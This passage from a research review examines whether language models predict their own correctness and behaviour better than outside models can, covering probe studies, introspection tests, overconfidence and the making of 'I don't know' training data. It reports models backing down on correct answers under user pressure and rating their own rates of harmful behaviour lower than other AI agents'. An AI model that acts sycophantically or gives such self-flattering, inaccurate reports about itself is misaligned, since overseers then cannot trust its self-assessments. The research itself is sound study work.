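Here AB is the AUROC when A predicts B, and so on. The self-advantage in this experiment is 0.013, so self-prediction puts about one more pair of questions in every hundred in the right order. All of this advantage comes from model B, possibly because B had seen A's entire dataset, while A had never seen B's web text and so had little evidence of which extra facts B had learned. With only one figure for each combination, the result could also be an accident of training.

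### Swapping predictors between companies

Xiao and colleagues ran a larger version of the crossed experiment with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Both models first answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and another model with the answer key graded them. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples from each model's graded answers. The prompt named the model to be predicted (the target), gave the question and asked whether the target would answer it correctly. The predictor's estimate was the probability it assigned to "yes". They tested the predictors on about 3,500 other questions, and repeated the whole procedure with the target's response included in the prompt.

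| Predictor → target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama → Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen → Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama → Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

Given only the question, Qwen predicted whether Llama would answer correctly about as accurately as Llama itself did (78.2% against 77.6%). Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they will be correct. This conclusion doesn't cover what models know about other aspects of their behaviour.

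However, accuracy is a crude measure here. Llama answered 78.3% of the exam correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been right about 78% of the time. All four question-only accuracies are at or slightly below that. Two predictors with such accuracies could still differ a good deal in what they know about which questions Llama gets right.

The AUROCs are more informative, since a constant answer would score 0.5. Qwen was the better predictor of both targets, as Xiao and colleagues' conclusion would suggest. But the AUROC averages 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for outside prediction, a self-advantage of about 0.013, as in the 2022 experiment. The same calculation gives 0.009 for a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. With 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so none of these differences is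 convincing by itself. Since they all favor self-prediction, a very small self-advantage seems at least as likely as none.

### Why the stronger model wins when it sees the answer

Qwen's greater knowledge of the exam helps it once the answers are visible, mostly when it judges Llama's. On Llama's answers, Qwen was 6 points more accurate than a strategy of always saying "yes", while Llama was only 2 points more accurate. On its own answers, Qwen was just 1 point more accurate than that strategy.

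A model that checks its own answer tends to repeat the mistake that produced it. If Llama has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it will choose that date and then judge it correct. Qwen can catch the error if it has learned the right date, but it likewise has more trouble catching its own errors. The self-advantage therefore turns negative when the answers are visible, at −0.017 for the two large models and −0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

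The effect is largest when the predictors differ a lot in ability. Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, judged its own answers correctly 68.7% of the time, while the larger Gemma3-27B judged the same answers correctly 83.1% of the time. The large model's knowledge of the subject helped much more than any knowledge the small model had of itself.

Fine-tuning might have hidden a model's natural ability to judge itself, so Xiao and colleagues also had five models judge themselves and one another without any training for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.84 when judging the other four models and 0.79 when judging itself.

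### One predictor for eight models

Because it mattered so little whether the predictor and the target were the same model, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a single predictor, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models. These models come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The predictor's input is the target's name, the question and the target's response.

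The table compares it with the target's own predictions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies across groups of predictions with similar probabilities.

| Target | Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Itself, untrained | 79.8% | 0.584 | 0.200 |
| | General | 82.2% | 0.849 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | Itself, untrained | 68.2% | 0.643 | 0.042 |
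| | General | 80.0% | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, untrained | 87.0% | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| | General | 87.1% | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 81.4% | 0.835 | 0.035 |
| | General | 83.4% | 0.867 | 0.021 |

The general predictor had never seen results from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, so its skill carries over to new models. But comparing it with untrained models is unfair, because training alone greatly improves calibration. The comparison on Qwen3-8B is fairer, since both predictors start from that model and both were trained. Even there, the general predictor had learned from eight times as many graded answers. Its better performance is evidence that the extra data helps more than being the model whose answers are predicted, but it doesn't show that an outsider with the same data would do better.

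Results for Llama3.1-8B, this time predicted from the question alone, better separate the effect of the predictor from the effect of its training data. Trained on its own record, Llama3.1-8B predicted whether its own answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.728. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same record, did about as well, at 0.735. Adding the records of seven other models raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC to 0.781, a much larger gain than changing the predictor had produced.

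Other models' results presumably help because they show which kinds of questions are hard for models in general. The general predictor seems to rely little on the target's identity. In a version that saw the chosen answer letter instead of the full response, removing the target's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 and accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. Most of the predictor's skill must come from judging the question and the answer, which it would do the same way for any target.

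A track record can also help without training. For each new question, Xiao and colleagues added the five most similar questions from the target's record to the prompt, with the target's graded answers. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC on Gemma3-27B's answers from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit.

The general predictor carried over less well to a new set of questions than to new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia did (an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. P(IK) had the same problem on arithmetic, where its ranking was sound but its probabilities were wrong. Readjusting the general predictor's probabilities with 5% of the trivia data cut the error to 0.031. These predictors saw the answers, so they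 could use their factual knowledge on the new questions. A predictor that sees only the question may lose more, because it depends on what it has learned about topics and difficulty.

### What agreement between models can hide

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these could miss privileged access even if it exists. On three sets of factual questions, the pairs of models tested were both right or both wrong 77–83% of the time. An outsider that can roughly estimate its own chance of answering correctly can therefore use that estimate as a good guide to the target's chance.

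Suppose an outsider and a target model each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and each is the only one right on another 10. If the outsider knows exactly which questions it will get right and assumes the target will get the same ones right, it will predict the target's results correctly on 80 questions, with an AUROC of 0.79, while knowing nothing specific about the target. A target with modest knowledge of its own state could easily be no better at predicting its own results.

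Ashuach and colleagues looked for such knowledge with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text). They recorded the hidden states in every fifth layer at the end of each question, before any answer, and trained a logistic regression to predict from them whether the target would answer correctly.

A self-probe read the target's own hidden states, and an outside probe read another model's for the same question. Both learned from the same labels, which came from the target's results. The targets were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and each also served as an outsider for the other two. Another outsider was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for purposes such as search and doesn't answer questions.

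On the full sets of factual questions, the self-probe's AUROC was on average 0.003 higher than the best outside probe's, with differences ranging from −0.012 to +0.021. Only Gemma's self-probe had a reliable lead. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models would answer correctly, so they may contain more information about the questions. On mathematics, the self-probes had no lead. These results so far agree with those of Xiao and colleagues.

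Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other does not. For facts, this left between about 800 and 2,300 questions per pair of models. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because within the subset the target is right exactly when the outsider is wrong. A retrained outside probe could learn to detect when the outsider is right and predict the opposite for the target. In the example with 100 questions, this would give a perfect score on the 20 disputed ones.

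With the original probes, the self-probe beat the best outside probe by 0.015 to 0.034 in all nine pairings of target model and factual dataset, and every lead was statistically significant. On mathematics, the differences ranged from −0.060 to +0.012, with no sign of a self-advantage. Probes built from small neural networks instead of logistic regressions showed the same pattern.

On factual questions, Ashuach and colleagues found almost no difference between self-probes and outside probes in the early layers. The self-probes' lead became reliable from around layer 10 to 15, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers examined, and then grew with depth. The researchers link this pattern to earlier evidence that models retrieve facts in their middle layers. Once a model has begun to retrieve a fact, its internal state may reflect whether the retrieval is working.

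In mathematics, no depth gave a consistent lead. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's difficulty comes from its structure, which any competent model can recognise. Timing could also matter, because the probes read the hidden states before the models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working for each problem, and those early states may not predict a slip made partway through. The smaller mathematics dataset also had only 142–216 disputed questions per pair, so its results are noisy.

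The probes probably detect, in large part, the target's familiarity with the people and things in the question. When the target was given only a question's names and nouns, the probes kept 54–75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. An outsider with similar training data would be familiar with most of the same names, which may be why the self-probe's lead is small even for facts.

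### How much an outsider loses

Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage for facts as about 5%. This figure is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

share = (self − outside) / (1 − outside)

Gemma's self-probe led by 0.034 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, which is 6.8% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. The average lead across the nine combinations was 0.022, so the self-probe ordered about two more pairs in every hundred correctly.

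The lead and the share are also enough to calculate each probe's AUROC. In the Gemma example, the outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. Across all nine combinations, the best outside probes scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, and the self-probes between about 0.50 and 0.57. So the self-probes were barely better than guessing on the questions where self-knowledge should matter most.

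These scores are averages over layers, including early ones that carry little useful information. In a version that compared the best layers instead and included a larger outsider, the self-probes led by 0.03–0.08 but scored only about 0.53–0.59.

The self-probe's lead on disputed questions is also hard to interpret, because on those questions the outsider's usual guide, its own results, becomes misleading. In the earlier example, the outsider that knew its own results perfectly had an AUROC of 0.79 on all the questions. On the disputed ones its AUROC would be zero, because the target is right exactly when the outsider is wrong. An outside probe could exploit this reversal if it were retrained, but without retraining it is penalized in a way the self-probe is not.

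Ashuach and colleagues answer a related objection, that disputed questions are unusually hard, which might favour the self-probe. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. That is a reasonable answer about difficulty, but it doesn't address the reversal, which would also make the outside probes lose more.

The result is still good evidence that some model-specific information exists. The reversal can hurt an outside probe only if the outsider's hidden states contain information about its own success that doesn't apply equally to the target. If hidden states reflected only general difficulty, neither probe would have a systematic lead. But the disagreement subset doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by using an outsider, because a developer can't identify the disputed questions without first grading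 both models' answers. On ordinary factual questions, the average loss was close to zero.

A fairer test would split all the questions by whether the outsider answered them correctly and calculate the AUROC separately in each group. The outsider's result is the same for every question in a group, so information about it could neither help nor mislead a probe. If the self-probe still did better, that would be easier to interpret as a real advantage.

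The range of models is also narrow. Besides the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ashuach and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as an outsider. When it was the target, it had leads of 0.022 and 0.015 on two of the factual datasets and none on the third. With this stronger outsider included, nine of the twelve leads for facts were significant. All of these models are far smaller than frontier systems, and researchers outside the companies can't read the hidden states of closed models. Larger models might have more access to their own state, or they might become better at predicting every model.

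### Information in the network and what the model reports

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on graded answers. Even if a probe finds information in a model's hidden states, the model may be unable to use that information when asked what it knows.

Tests of what models report give much weaker evidence of self-knowledge. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question. It then compared pairs of models on questions where one said yes and the other said no, to see whether the one that said yes did better. On factual questions based on Wikipedia, the average correlation was 0.037, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy.

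Mathematics looked like an exception, with an average of 0.072. But many of the models trained to reason were solving the problem before saying whether they could, which is different from knowing in advance. An outsider could do the same by running the target model.

*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with signals computed from their hidden states and output probabilities on the same task. Six open-weight models had to name a word from its definition. Before trying, each model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. These ratings barely predicted whether it would fail to name the word. Even a version designed to spread the ratings out had AUROCs of only 0.50–0.59, where 0.50 is chance. Probes on hidden states predicted failure better than chance, as did the probability that the model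 put on "yes" when asked the same thing as a yes-or-no question.

But the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted a model's failures better than any probe did, much as other people's results were a better predictor than the students' own feelings in 1986. This outside predictor had an advantage over Xiao and colleagues' question-only predictors because it used other models' results on the same item. It had no access to the target model's hidden states, so whatever those states add was less useful than the other five models' results.

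Training can bring out more of the information in a model's hidden states. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, their predictions correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on topics the training had not covered. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the trained predictions came from an added output and not from the model's words.

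On questions similar to the training data, the models' predictions followed actual accuracy, but on more distant questions they mainly followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high ratings to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

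Consistency is specific to each model, so it could account for part of a self-probe's lead. But it isn't strictly privileged information, because an outsider can measure it by asking the target model the same question several times and counting how often the answers match. This takes more computation than reading a probe but doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Probes can also detect a model's opinion of its answer instead of whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied probes that predict correctness in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. A model's judgment of its answer usually agrees with the facts, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers could be reading either. When the models were confident but mistaken about their own answers, the probes often ranked wrong answers that the model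 endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Self-prediction is therefore weak on confident errors, even with access to hidden states. These are also the errors that a better-informed outsider is most likely to catch once it sees the answer.

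## Are models more accurate about themselves than about others in other ways?

A model is hardly any better than an outsider at predicting which of its answers will be correct. But correctness depends on the facts as well as on the model. Which word a model will choose, or whether it will back down when a user objects, depends only on the model and its prompt, so self-knowledge should be easier to detect there.

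### Predicting a short answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the test that most later studies use or criticise. They asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second letter of their answer would be if they were given a particular list of animals to continue. They then gave the same model the list in a separate conversation and checked whether its prediction was correct. They asked for the second letter because a model could answer a question about the whole word by ignoring the hypothetical and continuing the list. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

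Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and other models on the same examples. They tested the fine-tuned models on types of prompt that were not in the training data. The table shows how often two of the models were right.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
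|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Self-prediction was about 15 percentage points more accurate on average across both models. Although GPT-4o was the more capable model, it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving at 35% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had a self-prediction advantage of less than one point.

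The trained models also seemed able to predict how varied their answers would be. For example, if a model continues a list with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked for the second letter of its answer, it should predict "a" 70% of the time. On this task, the average error was 9 points for Llama's self-predictions and 21 points for outside predictions. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so the models couldn't have learned these frequencies directly from them.

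Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulating itself. As it reads the hypothetical question, it works out what it would answer, then extracts the second letter. A model can probably work out one word this way before it replies, but not a whole story. This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive.

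The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether a model would change its answer after a user asked if it was sure. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Self-simulation would give a model limited help in predicting whether its answer will be correct, because a model that simulates a wrong answer usually can't tell that it is wrong. It could still show how consistent the model is, meaning how strongly it favours one answer. Yax and colleagues' trained models mainly followed this consistency on unfamiliar questions.

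### Comparing a model with its near copies

A model's predictions could fit its own behaviour best simply because it resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to rule out this explanation with 21 open models. Some were unrelated, and others were near copies that differed only in the random values their training started from.

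One study used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. It used the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences to determine which one the model was more likely to produce, and also asked the model directly which was better English. If models had privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near copy's.

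Song and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's reports and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Once they took into account how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the other model's. The result was the same when models chose between two words to continue a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no right continuation.

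These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly without it, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Another of Binder and colleagues' results partly answers the objection. They took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35% of the time and its old behaviour 22% of the time. The predictions fitted the current model better even though the earlier version was about as similar to it as another model can be.

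Other researchers had suggested that a model introspects if it writes a sentence and then uses that sentence to report correctly whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that anyone could read the sentence and make the same guess. They compare the model to a patient who learns of a fever by looking at a thermometer.

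In tests, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked to write a "factual" sentence, regardless of the real setting. They did no better than chance at judging either their own temperature or other models'. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge in general, because the sampling software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, leaving the network with no internal record of the setting.

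The same paper's definition of introspection is more widely useful. A process counts only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. A model that could report how consistent its answers would be without sampling them would qualify, because an outsider would have to run it many times to find out. Predicting the second letter of a short answer may not qualify, even though the paper cites Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access, because an outsider could run the model on the original prompt with about the same computation.

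### Predicting tendencies

An accurate self-description would be more valuable for a model's general tendencies, because a single run can't show how it behaves across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* tested such descriptions on nine kinds of behaviour. In one test, models answered exam questions in many subjects, and the researchers recorded how often each model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Predictors estimated this rate for each subject and were scored on how well their estimates correlated with the actual rates.

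| Predictor | Information used | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself | Its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The same record | 0.28 |
| Average of other models | Their measured behaviour in the same situation | 0.53 |

The analyst made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. The analyst's greater general ability may explain part of this lead, since half of the models it was compared with were small or mid-sized. But models predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's, so they don't seem to have combined the record with any inside knowledge.

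For some behaviours, there was little to know about a particular model in the first place. The paper estimates how much of the predictable variation is specific to one model as

share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 56%. For accuracy in different exam subjects, the share was only about 4%, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. Poor self-prediction of exam accuracy is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. But self-prediction was also poor in tests of whether AI agents follow policies, where the share was as high as about 97%. Those tests involve long interactions, which are hard for any predictor to forecast.

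The researchers also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Practice on single prompts didn't help them predict rates. The researchers' explanation is that a model forms its answer to one prompt while processing that prompt, but no single computation contains its tendency across hundreds of prompts. This would explain why the method worked for Binder and colleagues but not in this study.

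### Predicting the effect of an edit

Two other studies asked models whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. But when the researchers showed the models the edit and asked whether it would change their answer, both answered no.

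Training on many such cases improved the self-predictions of three open models. Zeng and colleagues then had trained models predict one another. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself. When they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, self-prediction had an advantage on one task, estimating how likely an edit was to change the answer, but they found no consistent pattern.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used behaviour they found in real conversations. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and the model apparently relied on those names instead of following the arithmetic. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts.

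Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits, both on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the effects on the other as well as the other predicted them on itself. In a related test, models trained on their own behaviour did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation. Apparently, a careful observer can work out most of what the trained models had learned about themselves.

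### When a model explains itself

Self-explanations do seem to contain something specific to the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy from the explanation by the gap between accuracy without it and perfect accuracy, as Ashuach and colleagues did for probes.

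If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The gain was then 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller, depending on the family. Without explanations, the predictors were wrong about a third of the time, so a model's own explanations led to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred than the replacements did.

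Unlike in Binder and colleagues' study, the outside models explained their own decisions and had no record of how the first model had decided other cases. An outsider with such a record might do just as well. Models that reason before answering can also base their explanations on reasoning that the outsiders didn't see. However, Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first, also had a statistically significant advantage, though it was the smallest, at 1.7 points.

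Self-explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5–15% of cases. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it wouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Why the results differ

The results are easier to reconcile if a model has a large self-advantage only when it works out what it has to predict while reading the question and an outsider has no good way to infer it. The second letter of a short answer meets both conditions. The model can work out the word in advance, and knowing how models behave in general doesn't tell an outsider which animal this one will name.

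By contrast, backing down under pressure happens later in a conversation, and an outsider can learn the usual pattern from a record. To predict the effect of an edit, a model has to work out two answers, which are often long, and compare them. Factual knowledge is probably in between, since a model may start to retrieve a fact as it reads the question, but other models tend to know the same facts.

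Training also matters. Binder and colleagues found a large advantage only after training the models on their own behaviour, while many of the negative results come from models without such training. But lack of training can't explain the results of Zeng and colleagues or Karvonen and colleagues, who did train their models this way.

### Confidence before trying

Models can also be too optimistic about their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, every model overestimated how well it would do on coding tasks, but most still did better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve.

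In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine coding jobs in a row. Each success earned a dollar and each failure cost a dollar. The researchers chose jobs of which the model could do about half, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. Although the models could see how their earlier jobs had turned out, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50% by the ninth job.

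Some Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did earn much more as they went along, mainly because they accepted fewer jobs. They became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so their poor decisions came mostly from inflated estimates.

On longer programming tasks, in which a model could use tools up to 70 times, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned first were no better at predicting their success than those that didn't.

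In these experiments, models assessed only themselves. They might be just as optimistic about any other system, in which case the problem would be a general tendency to expect success.

### Whose answer is it?

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it. The researchers showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with one of the four options as the answer. The answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other. The model then rated how confident it was that the answer was correct. The researchers repeated this for all four options, so the model's "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen.

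| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer | Same for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Words, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The size of the effect varied a lot between models. On the percentage question, it was 35 points for Qwen3-30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. That question also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. This small difference in wording may have contributed, but it is part of the same effect if the cause is that the model treats the answer as its own.

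Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own answers because it assumes it wouldn't have given them unless it was confident. That assumption would often be reasonable in ordinary use, when the model has chosen the answer itself, but it was unjustified here because the researchers had supplied the answer. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, should have had the opposite effect and made the models more confident in the user's answer.

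Their remedy is to present the model's answer as if it came from the user. This reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the model gave its confidence, but models remained overconfident. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's average confidence across them should be 25%. It was 50–79% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 34–61% when they appeared as the user's.

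### Asking in the third person

Asking a model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, can also help when the question is about behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they rated themselves higher on tests of ability. The general question avoided much of this bias in their own favour and predicted behaviour at least as well.

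Asking in the third person therefore seems sensible, mainly because it corrects the overall level of the estimates. It is less likely to improve their ranking, since lowering every estimate equally leaves the ranking unchanged. In the experiment with users' answers, the model could already see the answers, so the effect may be smaller when it judges a question before answering.

A question about AI systems in general is also limited because its answer is the same for every target model. To make a prediction specific to one model, the predictor needs information about that model, such as its track record.

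### What a track record can teach

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) studied 27 open and 6 proprietary models that process images as well as text. They gave each model a description of a type of task, such as counting objects or solving maths problems with diagrams, along with two examples. The model then estimated how many of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly.

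The open models estimated their own accuracy at 84% on average, but it was 72%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead underestimated theirs by 12 and 18 points, so lowering every model's estimates would make some of those estimates less accurate.

The models were also poor at predicting which tasks would be hard for them. GLM-4.6V-Flash estimated its accuracy at 80% on questions about spatial relations and 82% on visual maths, but it scored 88% and 52%. Across pairs of tasks, the open models' estimates matched the harder task 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Picking the task on which the other open models had lower average accuracy was right 94% of the time.

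Kim and Moon then included as many as 15 of each model's earlier answers in the prompt, marked right or wrong. The models mostly repeated the share of these answers marked right. Without the marks, the same answers helped little. A developer can calculate this share directly, so there is little reason to ask the model for it.

A short record is noisy, however. If a model gets 72% of some kind of question right, the share correct in a record of 15 answers will typically be off by

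√(0.72 × 0.28 / 15) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. Pulling this figure towards other models' average accuracy can reduce the error. If that average were also off by about 12 points, for unrelated reasons, the midpoint between the two would be off by only about 8. Shan and colleagues' formula works in the same way when it combines an initial estimate with a few graded answers. Neither figure requires the target to judge itself.

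Training on past accuracy had much the same effect as the record. The models learned how accurate they were overall, even on new kinds of task, but when given two new kinds, they identified the harder one only 48–68% of the time. Models trained on another model's accuracy were just as good at identifying the harder kind. Feedback had a similar effect on the people in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

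More information about a model's particular strengths and weaknesses appeared once it started answering. Kim and Moon gave each model five questions of each kind, without telling it whether its answers were right, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to those answers. This average had a correlation of 0.26 with how much stronger or weaker the model was than other models' results would suggest, compared with 0.12 for the predictions the models made beforehand. The confidence the models stated in words right after answering contained little of this information.

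## How is the data that teaches a model to say "I don't know" made?

"I don't know the capital of Australia" is a claim about the speaker, so it can be true of one model and false of another. A model can misrepresent its knowledge by guessing in the same tone it uses for facts it has learned, or by saying "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly. Training data meant to prevent one of these errors can easily cause the other.

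### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, covers both errors. Under its rules, Claude models should admit a lack of knowledge when it is relevant, and should not convey beliefs "with more or less confidence" than they have. The rules apply to sincere assertions, so a character in a story can claim ignorance without breaking them. Claude may also keep an opinion to itself, but it may not give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy.

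OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the October 2026 revision, honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

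In an earlier version of its guidance, OpenAI (2025) asked models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, but allowed a false "I don't know" in rare cases. For example, if a user was trying to confirm that certain chemicals could be combined into a weapon, the model could reply that it wasn't aware of any such use. Developers can't find examples like this by testing what a model knows, because the reply is meant to protect the information.

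For ordinary questions, developers need to know when "I don't know" would be honest, and that differs from one model to another.

### Why it matters who writes the answers

The simplest way to teach a model how to answer is to have people write good answers and fine-tune the model to imitate them. This causes problems because the writer and the model know different things. Leo Gao argued this in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley.

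Suppose the writer of a training example correctly states the year a bridge opened. If the model learned that year in its earlier training, the example teaches it to state what it knows. If it didn't, the example will probably teach it to name a plausible year whenever someone asks for one. If the writer doesn't know the year and answers "I don't know", but the model did learn it, the example teaches the model to withhold what it knows.

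The same writer can cause both problems. Suppose the model can answer 60 of 100 questions and the writer can answer 80, including 50 of the model's 60. Then 30 of the writer's answers encourage the model to guess, and 10 of the writer's "I don't know" responses encourage it to withhold an answer it knows. An expert who could answer all 100 would remove those 10 examples but increase the number that encourage guessing to 40. The same applies when the writer is another language model.

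Training a model to say "I don't know" assumes that something inside the model distinguishes facts it knows from facts it doesn't, so that training can link the phrase to that difference. Without such a signal, even perfect labels could teach a model only which topics and kinds of question to avoid. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) found evidence of a signal in six small open models, where the probabilities a model gave to the words of its own answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73–0.86.

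There is also evidence that new facts in the training data cause errors. In a 2024 paper, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and other researchers found that a model was slow to learn new facts from fine-tuning. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it already knew.

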